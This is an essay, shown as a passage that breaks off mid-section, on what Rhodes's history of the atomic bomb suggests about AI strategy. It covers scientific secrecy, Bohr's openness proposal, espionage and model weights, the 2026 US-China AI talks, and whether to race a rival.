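# Richard Rhodes's The Making of the Atomic Bomb as a model for AI strategy

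## The book and why people who build AI read it

*The Making of the Atomic Bomb* is a history of the first nuclear weapons by the American journalist Richard Rhodes. Simon & Schuster published it in 1986, at 886 pages in hardcover. It won the National Book Award, the National Book Critics Circle Award and, in 1988, the Pulitzer Prize for General Nonfiction. Rhodes follows nuclear physics from its beginnings early in the twentieth century, through the Manhattan Project (the secret American programme that built the bomb with British help), to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since about 2023 the book has gained a second readership among people who build artificial intelligence or work on its safety. Some of them look to it for guidance on when to keep research secret, whether to race a rival, and how much say scientists keep over what they make.

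Rhodes came to physics as an outsider. He had written novels and magazine journalism, and his scientific training amounted to a Yale course that he and his classmates called "Physics for Poets", but he found the early papers in the field clear enough to follow. Twenty-one participants gave him interviews or answered his letters, and he drew on the oral histories of the American Institute of Physics, so the book often quotes the scientists at length. I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate who had taken part in the wartime work, called it an epic worthy of Milton, though some historians have had more reservations.

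The book has three parts. It opens with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist few general readers know. *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023), a review of the book, notes that he had impressed Einstein as a student. The first part, roughly a third of the book, covers the physics and the people in Europe who did it, and ends with the discovery of fission. Almost nobody in this part is trying to build a weapon. The second part covers the war and the Manhattan Project. The third covers the test in the New Mexico desert and then Hiroshima, where Rhodes devotes many pages to survivors' testimony, much of it hard to read.

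| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard, in London, conceives of a nuclear chain reaction |
| December 1938 | The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find that neutrons split uranium |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter, which Szilard had prepared, alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a uranium bomb |
| 1942 | The United States commits itself fully and the army takes charge |
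| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test explosion |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

### The physics, and the AI terms that go with it

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus by a neutron, which releases energy and more neutrons. It surprised physicists, who had pictured the nucleus as a hard little rock and had been hammering at it with protons, whose positive charge the nucleus repels. A neutron has no charge, so it can drift in. In *Richard Rhodes* (2023), Rhodes told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a uranium nucleus resembles a wobbling balloon full of water, an image adapted from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The force that binds the protons only just outweighs the electrical force that drives them apart. The arriving neutron makes the nucleus wobble harder, and if it stretches into a dumbbell, the two ends repel each other and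 it breaks.

Each fission releases two or three neutrons. In a chain reaction these cause further fissions, so the number grows exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Rhodes says that an explosion that destroys a city takes 80 generations. The last generation alone contains about 2^80, or 10^24, fissions, and all the generations together use up roughly a kilogram of uranium. (Exact doubling is an idealisation, because some neutrons never cause a fission.) The whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second. The late release of energy is its most instructive feature. After 70 generations the bomb has released about a thousandth of its total energy, and the last ten release the rest.

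A small lump of metal can't sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they hit a nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain one, and it determined whether the bomb was a practical weapon. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, estimated the critical mass of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. Their figure of about one pound was far too low. Rhodes gives 125 pounds, but even that is a ball only about 18 centimetres across, which an aircraft can easily carry. Frisch and Peierls also estimated that a plant to separate the uranium-235 would cost no more than a battleship.

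The comparison also requires a few AI terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Scaling laws are patterns, found by experiment, in which a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, even when the method stays the same. Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) credits the concept to Dario Amodei, who worked on it at OpenAI and now runs the rival company Anthropic.

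People in AI often loosely call this curve exponential. In a scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion, so each further gain takes more computing power than the last. The exponential growth is mainly in the computing power companies buy. People also can't predict from a lower error exactly which new abilities a model will have. Still, someone who trusts the curve can use small, unimpressive results to form a view about large ones several years away, and that experience leads many AI researchers to read Rhodes.

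### Who reads it

People were interested in the bomb as a precedent before the book became fashionable. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) proposed the bomb's development as a case study for AI and other new technologies because, he argued, teams in many countries had known in advance how much was at stake. He thinks it is hard to reason about a technology that does not yet exist, and that one completed example helps.

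In May 2023 Patel told Rhodes that the book had become "a cult classic in AI", which Rhodes had not known, and said that people working on AI had recommended it to him. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out two months later and no doubt sold many copies, but the book already had its following in AI by then. That July Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that a generation of AI researchers treated the book like a Bible. In August *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, gave an account by a reader who had kept hearing great things about the book and finally took it on holiday, which suggests that it was spreading by word of mouth. These are well-placed observers' impressions rather than a count of readers, and "a generation" may overstate the number.

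The best evidence that named people in AI read the book comes from Anthropic. Amodei recommended it on Ezra Klein's podcast in April 2024. The New York Times' notes for the episode, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, list it first, followed by the *Expanse* science-fiction novels and Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, on how Europe went to war in 1914. In late 2025 Rhodes travelled to San Francisco to speak to the company's employee book club, which had ordered 100 copies. He gave the club a calmer view of new technology than it may have expected. Cory Weinberg of The Information, who visited Rhodes at home in Seattle in August 2026, described the book as essential reading for Anthropic's staff and one of Amodei's favourites. Rhodes, who is 89, had never met Amodei.

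Weinberg also reported that Amodei identifies with Szilard. That June, in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interviewer had asked him whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that developed the bomb. According to a published summary of the shorter broadcast, Amodei chose Szilard over Oppenheimer, then stressed the need for checks and balances.

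### What they find in it

Patel told Rhodes the main reason people who build AI read the book. The book starts with faint scientific hints, and AI researchers believe they have had their own, first a method that can learn almost anything from examples, then a curve that seems to reach human-level intelligence if extended far enough. "They must be at page 400 in their minds," Patel said. Page 400 is a little under halfway through the book.

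Amodei describes the same experience. In the conversation with Klein, which a blog reposted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he said there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". In 2026 he told Bloomberg about living on a "smooth exponential", on which nothing seems to happen for a long time and then everything does. He said he had watched the graph and expected Anthropic to lead the industry in revenue and valuation at about the time it did. Someone with that experience would probably enjoy a book about physicists who understood, years before the newspapers or the generals, what the last ten generations of a chain reaction would do.

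The physicists had stronger grounds for their expectations, though, at least after 1938. Once they heard about fission, they could reproduce it with equipment they already had. Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, read the news in a barber's chair and ran to his laboratory with his hair half cut. One of Oppenheimer's students told Rhodes that within a week there was a bad drawing of a bomb on Oppenheimer's blackboard. The physicists knew the mechanism and could do the calculations. Amodei made a more modest claim in 2024, that the predictions had held for a few years and he expected "by induction" that they would continue to hold.

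Szilard in 1933 falls somewhere in between. His case ought to make forecasters a little uneasy, because he correctly foresaw the chain reaction but had no way of knowing when it would be achieved. He understood the mechanism, and his biographer William Lanouette, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview*, credits him with the theory of both the chain reaction and critical mass. But he had not found an element that would sustain the reaction. He spent years on the wrong candidates and had all but given up by December 1938, when fission was discovered in Berlin.

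People at the AI companies also recognise something of themselves in the physicists Rhodes describes. The world had only about a thousand physicists in 1900, Rhodes told Patel, and the subject was still so obscure in the 1930s that Alvarez told people at cocktail parties he was a chemist, to save explaining. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian who ended up at Los Alamos, remembered physics before the bomb as almost a spiritual quest. Amodei told Bloomberg that faith in scaling, which Anthropic's founders shared, was once a "counter-cultural" position. He and his sister Daniela, a co-founder, grew up wanting "to save the world together", and The Information attributes much of the company's success to its employees' conviction that they are historic actors. Some of Amodei's habits at OpenAI also resembled those at Los Alamos. He wrote some of his early memos there on computers with no internet connection,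 so that nobody could hack them remotely.

Because the field was small, a government that wanted a bomb in 1942 had to rely on a few hundred specialists, many of them refugees, and could not train replacements in time. An AI researcher whom several companies want to hire may well read Rhodes's chapters on these physicists as a story about bargaining power, and wonder why they used theirs so little.

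Readers also worry about repeating the scientists' mistakes. Patel pressed Rhodes on why almost none of the scientists left once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Readers draw the wider lesson that researchers have great power over whether a technology comes to exist but much less over what happens to it afterwards. For this reason, some people who work on AI governance get the most from the closing chapters, where the scientists and officials begin to understand what the weapon means for relations between states.

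The book can serve as a warning, since it shows intelligent and mostly decent people, with a good reason for each step, making something they could not control. But a hasty reader can also take it as a manual for getting a result in three years by gathering the best minds in one place and giving them unlimited money and a rival to fear. The story supports that reading quite well up to the Trinity test, and the survivors of Hiroshima appear only after it. *AI researchers' challenges*, from the newsletter Interconnects, objects to comparing AI work with the Manhattan Project at all. It argues that pressure on the leading laboratories to make the comparison adds confusion to an already tense time, and that some of the analogies fail on technical grounds. It recommends repairing the norms of AI research and forgetting about a "super project".

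There is also vanity in the comparison. People who liken their work to the atomic bomb imply that it matters more than almost anything else, and it is flattering to be compared to Rhodes's physicists. Amodei's preference for Szilard therefore deserves some scrutiny. Szilard was the first to have both the idea and misgivings about it, but he never ran the laboratory. Amodei heads a company that Bloomberg put at $965 billion in June 2026, and his job is much closer to that of Oppenheimer or General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the entire project.

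Vanity is only part of why people who build AI read the book. Amodei told Klein that so much power in private hands made him uncomfortable, and that when people ask what he will do with AGI his reaction is "who do you think you're talking to? Like a king?" Szilard is also an awkward hero to choose, because he prepared the letter that started the American bomb programme and then, after Germany's surrender, tried and failed to prevent the bomb's use.

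## Secrecy and openness: Szilard's and Bohr's proposals

Szilard spent much of 1939 and 1940 trying to stop other physicists from publishing, and people who worry about dangerous AI research have cited his campaign as a precedent. He wanted to keep a discovery from Hitler's government while few people anywhere understood its importance. Bohr, who disliked secrecy in science, was working on a different problem when he spent part of 1944 trying to get Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union would get the bomb sooner or later, and he wanted to avoid an arms race when it did.

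It helps to separate four practices that people often discuss as simply "secrecy" or "openness".

| Practice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-imposed secrecy | Scientists agree to withhold dangerous results, without an order from the state | American physicists hold back papers on fission in 1940 |
| Compartmentalization | The army tells each worker only what the job requires | General Groves's rules for the Manhattan Project |
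| Open publication | Scientists print their results for anyone to read | A French group publishes on fission in *Nature* in 1939 |
| Openness (Bohr's sense) | Governments tell rival governments about a weapon and accept mutual inspection | Bohr's proposal to Roosevelt in 1944 |

### Szilard's campaign

Szilard began by applying for a patent in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission, so the patent had to be conditional. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard in effect claimed that if some nuclear process starts with one neutron and releases more than one, a chain reaction will follow. British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and keep it secret, and in 1936 Szilard gave his to the Admiralty. Wellerstein thinks he mainly wanted officials to notice the idea and pay for research, which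 they didn't do.

Szilard already had a wider scheme in mind, which Spencer Weart reconstructs from letters and cables in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found the idea alien, and some suspected that he took out patents to make money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

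When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he guessed was also working on fission. He warned that bombs might become possible if each fission released more than one neutron, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, but he did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases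 neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to delay publication, and he reluctantly went along with the majority. When Fermi learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can grow. He also expected the French to agree to secrecy eventually, because otherwise the Americans would be reading French results while withholding their own.

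At the end of March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold further papers. Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

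The French called the proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late. They had heard of an American news release that seemed to reveal the result, though it concerned a different, harmless emission of neutrons. Szilard corrected the mistake the next day, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish. His group's second paper, on 22 April, estimated between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

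Joliot-Curie's refusal was more reasonable than it looks now. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The French thought a bomb was many years off because they imagined one made from tons of natural uranium. They also could not believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, proposed as far as they knew by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Voluntary secrecy works only if every capable group joins, and a group that expects another to publish has little reason to wait.

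Szilard had more success in promoting secrecy once the war had begun. The American government left the matter to the physicists, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Szilard withheld his own long paper on reactors and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. A senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to withhold his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. The result was valuable because it showed that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on turning common uranium into a new fissile element, later named plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

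On 15 June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, without seeing the connection with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

Graphite is the best evidence that the campaign mattered. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to scarce heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly kept from them by sabotaging the plant in Norway. Fermi's figure might have corrected this mistake. But Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. Withholding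 the plutonium paper probably made even less difference to Germany, where physicists worked out the idea themselves by July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard.

Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether the story of Szilard's foresight was true. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that he had made several important and correct predictions, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later efforts did keep sensitive results out of print and, judging by what one could have expected at the time, probably slowed the German project. This may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy was a limited success at best, and much of that success depended on the war, which is relevant to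 AI researchers who hope to keep a dangerous result quiet.

Wellerstein considers the campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. Szilard did not intend that legacy. The system's founders had thought of it as temporary, but civilian officials took it over, then the army did, and it became permanent.

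### How the secrets got out

Groves's compartmentalization kept Americans ignorant of their own programme. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a war plan of January 1946 in which staff officers targeted 17 Soviet cities and assumed they would need 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Groves could also win arguments by pointing out what his opponents did not know. He told the government that the American monopoly would last for many years, and his rules stifled Szilard and others who expected the Soviet Union to catch up quickly.

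The rules worked much less well against Soviet intelligence. The silence itself had been a clue to Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and correctly inferred why. Even TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

Spies gave the Soviet Union the details. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that found a uranium bomb feasible. American scientists got the report at about the same time, perhaps slightly later. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later passed on detailed documents about the plutonium bomb. By 1944 the head of the Soviet programme was reviewing a batch of some 3,000 pages, and a later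 Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 pages. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union one to two years.

Ord concludes from this record that AI safety research has to go on alongside the development of more powerful systems. Some people have suggested leaving the work on safety and control until just before systems reach general intelligence. That plan requires a laboratory to have a large enough lead over its rivals to stop and do the work. Ord expects that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within two months to two years of each breakthrough, so rivals would be close behind and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

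The range roughly fits the wartime cases. The MAUD summary reached Moscow about two months after the British finished the report, and the Soviets heard of plutonium about two years after Americans first isolated it. But Ord is too quick to infer that losing the ideas means losing the lead. The Soviet Union had detailed information on the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because it had to find uranium and build an industry. A rival that steals only a training method must likewise find the computing power to use it. A rival that steals model weights can skip the training altogether, so such a theft would be worse than Fuchs's espionage.

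A laboratory might therefore reply that it will guard the weights more closely than Groves guarded the bomb. This reply has some merit, because weights are a large file on a limited number of machines, and a company can restrict access and watch for large transfers. Groves had to worry about what thousands of scientists knew. Ord concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including many sympathisers in the West while the Soviet Union was an ally.

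Methods are harder to protect, since AI researchers change employers, and a company that sells access to a model shows everyone what is possible. Ord thinks that knowing a bomb was possible mattered a good deal in the 1940s, when governments hesitated to spend heavily on a weapon that might not work, and the Soviets scaled up their programme right after Hiroshima. Rivals have stayed close in AI too. In September 2026, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the leading American ones. Their developers may have reached that level by their own work, by reading published research or by copying, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. The gap also doesn't show how well any laboratory would resist spying by a determined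 state. Fuchs began passing secrets in 1941 and did not confess until January 1950, so an absence of known thefts would not be very reassuring. The cause of the narrow gap hardly matters for Ord's practical conclusion, because a lead of a few months leaves little time for safety work either way.

### Bohr's proposal and its fate

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, crossing to Sweden in a small boat and then flying to Britain in the bomb bay of a Mosquito. His headgear was too small, according to The New York Review of Books, and he lost consciousness during the flight. In England he was astonished to learn how far the Allied project had gone.

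Bohr thought about the bomb in terms he had developed for physics. In quantum theory, his principle of complementarity holds that an electron behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a particle in others, and that physicists need both descriptions even though no single picture combines them. He saw the bomb as both a mortal danger and a chance to end large wars, since it could make them too destructive for any country to want. But he thought governments had to act before the arms race began.

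Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. (Ord reverses the order and has an enthusiastic Roosevelt sending Bohr on to London.) Bohr urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to start negotiating over its control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, he called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing plants.

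Churchill rejected the idea outright. Roosevelt tended to avoid disagreeing with people in person, and Bohr left thinking he had made an impression. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a memorandum refusing to tell the world about the project and calling for inquiries into Bohr, in case he leaked information to the Russians. The Soviets had obtained the MAUD summary three years earlier.

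Some of Bohr's ideas reappeared after the war in proposals to put dangerous nuclear materials and plants under international control. Oppenheimer was the main author of one, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. He and his colleagues thought inspectors alone could not stop a government from cheating, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use, while countries kept their power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs in stages.

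Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to negotiate at the United Nations, changed the plan before he presented it in June. He demanded swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to give up both at the start. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that every country destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty, at a time when only the United States had any. Each government was asking the other to disarm or expose itself first, and the plan failed when the Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the final vote in December.

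Ord makes a fair case that the Allies missed a chance in 1944 by not telling the Soviets about the bomb. The Soviets already had much of the secret through their spies, so telling them would have given away little. Silence also did harm. In early 1945 a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, told Moscow that Britain and the United States were trying to corner the world's uranium, and Ord points out that this gave the Soviets evidence that their allies were working against them.

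Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They call the failure of 1946 "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and better diplomacy would not have changed that. They also describe Soviet atomic diplomacy as largely Stalin's personal decision, citing the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*. They acknowledge, though, that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

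Their evidence counts heavily against the Baruch Plan and less heavily against Bohr's proposal. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin two years earlier, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and before anyone had used the bomb. But Stalin already knew about the American project and had started his own. He would probably have wanted a bomb whatever Roosevelt told him, and candour could at most have let negotiations begin with less suspicion.

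In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Bohr was still arguing for openness, and in June he made his case in public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950): "Full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security." *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the letter's first Russian publication, 35 years later.

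### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The closest thing to Bohr's proposal in AI is an arrangement that the United States and China announced after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments on the arrangement, which consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit still ended without a formal agreement on AI.

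The two governments set the next exchange for no later than November, and Trump and Xi held further talks in Shenzhen that month. The September commitments were limited. In the wording that ChinaTechNews.com quotes, the dialogue is only for exchanging views, and neither government defines an AI incident. It is unclear whether a stolen model would count, or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers.

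Bohr would have recognised the first step, in which rival governments talk about a dangerous technology before a catastrophe forces them to. The two countries are also further along than Roosevelt and Stalin were in 1944, in that neither pretends to the other that it has no programme. But Bohr wanted each side to see what the other was doing. Neither government has publicly offered to disclose what its most capable systems can do or to admit inspectors, and whether anyone could verify an AI agreement is a difficult question. An incident channel is useful in a crisis, but it does not oblige either government to show the other its work.

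Bohr's kind of openness doesn't support publishing AI model weights, though advocates of publication could also easily cite him. He wanted governments to know about one another's weapons so that they could agree to control them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the most detailed plan in that spirit, would have put nearly all the dangerous material under the control of one international body. A company that releases weights gives the capability itself to everyone, including governments and groups that have accepted no inspection, and it can't take the copies back.

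In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, wrote to Truman in favour of exchanging scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union. He argued that this would not give away the bomb, because the real secret lay in the details of construction and manufacture. Under Bush's distinction, model weights belong with manufacturing, since they are the finished product of an expensive process. Other arguments for releasing weights, such as letting outside researchers study the models and keeping a few companies from controlling the technology, have to be judged on their own merits. Bohr's example better supports a company that tells rival governments and the public what its models can do but keeps the weights secret.

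## Arms races and the power of scientists

Szilard wanted both secrecy and an American bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, used Rhodes's book to argue that this fear was based on a mistake and that people worried about AI could easily repeat it. His argument has four premises.

1. The scientists who called for an American bomb, and then built it, believed they were racing Hitler.
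2. Germany was not racing, because it had decided against a crash programme by June 1942.
3. The United States would not have sprinted (run a crash programme to get the bomb before a feared rival did) if leading scientists had not called for it and joined it.
4. The sprint brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade.

Belfield's second case is from the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years and pressed for a crash build-up. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. He expects that well-meaning researchers will similarly become convinced that a dangerous rival is about to build AGI, and will demand a sprint to build it first. The sprint would cost about $84 billion a year if it took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project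 did at its peak. His first piece of advice is to make sure that a race exists before joining it.

He doesn't blame the physicists, and thinks they were arguably right on the information they had.

### Testing the premises

The physicists' fear of a German bomb is well documented. Ord quotes the 1940 memorandum in which Frisch and Peierls warned that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so the best reply was to be able to threaten Germany with another. Frisch later said he had carried on because Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Einstein as saying he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

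Nobody in Washington knew that Germany had already dropped out when the United States made its major commitment to the bomb. Ord dates that commitment from September 1942, when Groves took over, three months after Germany's decision. The timing alone makes Belfield's case look even stronger, but Rhodes told Patel that only a human source could have revealed how far the Germans had got, and the Allies had none. One clue arrived in 1943, when Bohr brought a rough sketch he had received from Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Los Alamos, looked at it and asked whether the Germans planned to throw a reactor at them.

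The Allies knew little about the German programme, which excuses the physicists but also supports Belfield's advice. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied on the programme so little when they worked so hard to sabotage its heavy water. The Americans made a great effort to find out the truth only after D-Day, when they had already spent much of the bomb project's money.

Better spying might not have settled the matter, though. Ord considers the German threat serious even in hindsight. Germany had started early, and it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, so it could have paid for a bomb. In April 1942 its physicists built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Heisenberg later saw that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme, but he and his colleagues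 had not asked. Even if a spy had correctly reported that June that Germany had no crash programme, a careful official would still have worried about the following year.

Roosevelt's first response to the Einstein letter was a small committee. The American programme spent only about $15 million in the three years after the letter reached him, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. This contradicts the usual story, which John Mark Hansen, a political scientist, repeated in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* when he wrote that the letter "launched the United States on the crash course".

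The British sent the MAUD report to the United States in 1941, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the British results, and they pressed the case in Washington. Roosevelt approved the programme that October. Szilard said after the war that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners", and that Oliphant should be the first to receive it.

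This history makes Einstein's letter less important, but Belfield's claim about scientists mostly holds, because Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Lawrence were scientists too. They succeeded through a credible estimate that the bomb was feasible and persistent lobbying. An AI researcher who wants to avoid starting a sprint might therefore worry less about signing an alarming letter than about writing the technical report that convinces a government the project is feasible. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a government that had the MAUD report might have gone ahead regardless of who was urging it.

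Rhodes told Patel that the bomb was "essentially inevitable", though it would have come more slowly without the war. Belfield can accept that, because he claims only a delay. The length of the delay is a guess, and five years is as defensible as ten. Belfield argues that no government would easily have justified the expense in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only with the help of its spies. But the MAUD report put the cost of a plant for ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million, less than a fortieth of what the American plants cost. A government that believed the figure could have started cheaply and then found it hard to stop. Small teams also got centrifuges working after the war, which separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods. A bomb built in the 1950s would have been cheaper, so more countries could have afforded one.

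Belfield also suggests that governments would have had a better chance of controlling the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. That may be right, but they would have been negotiating over a weapon nobody had seen used. Edward Teller argued in July 1945 that using the bomb in war might help prevent a nuclear war by showing people how terrible it was. Most of the atomic scientists thought that using it would set a precedent for using it again, and Ord can't say which effect was stronger.

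The choice of cases is also a problem. Belfield picked two races that turned out to be illusory, and he acknowledges errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. His cases show that very clever people can wrongly believe they are in a race, but not how often this happens.

### When a sprint is worth the risk

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows where people who accept the same history can still disagree. Suppose that p is the chance that the rival is racing, r is how much a sprint cuts his chance of winning, L is the loss if he wins, and C is the harm that comes from haste. Sprinting pays if

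p × r × L > C

If r = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 10, the left side is 50p, so sprinting is worthwhile only if p is above 0.2. A physicist in 1940 who thought there was a 50% chance that Germany was racing would have sprinted. By the end of 1944, with p close to zero, the same physicist should have stopped.

The formula also gives the value of knowing whether the rival is racing. If p is 0.3, a government that sprints without checking can expect to gain 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5. A government that could learn the truth first would sprint only if the rival was racing, gaining 40 in those cases and nothing in the others, for an average of 12. The information is therefore worth 7, compared with 10 for the harm of haste. In practice, checking takes time, and a late start makes the sprint less likely to work.

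Most disagreement about AI concerns L and C. Someone who sets L at 1,000, because the rival would dominate the world for good, will sprint even if there is only a 3 per cent chance that the rival is racing. Someone who thinks a hurried project could itself produce a system nobody controls might set C at 50. With L back at 100, sprinting is then never worthwhile, even if the rival is certainly racing. Belfield's advice to check for a race would help neither person much.

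The formula leaves out the fact that p depends partly on what the sprinter does. A country that sprints because its rival might be racing makes the rival more likely to race. This mattered in the 1940s, when Ord thinks signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly.

### After the German threat faded

The scientists lost much of their influence over how the bomb would be used at about the time they secured funding for it. When Vannevar Bush took the MAUD findings to Roosevelt, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same. He left policy to a small committee of senior people, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he wanted to silence Lawrence, whose lobbying had just helped get the project started.

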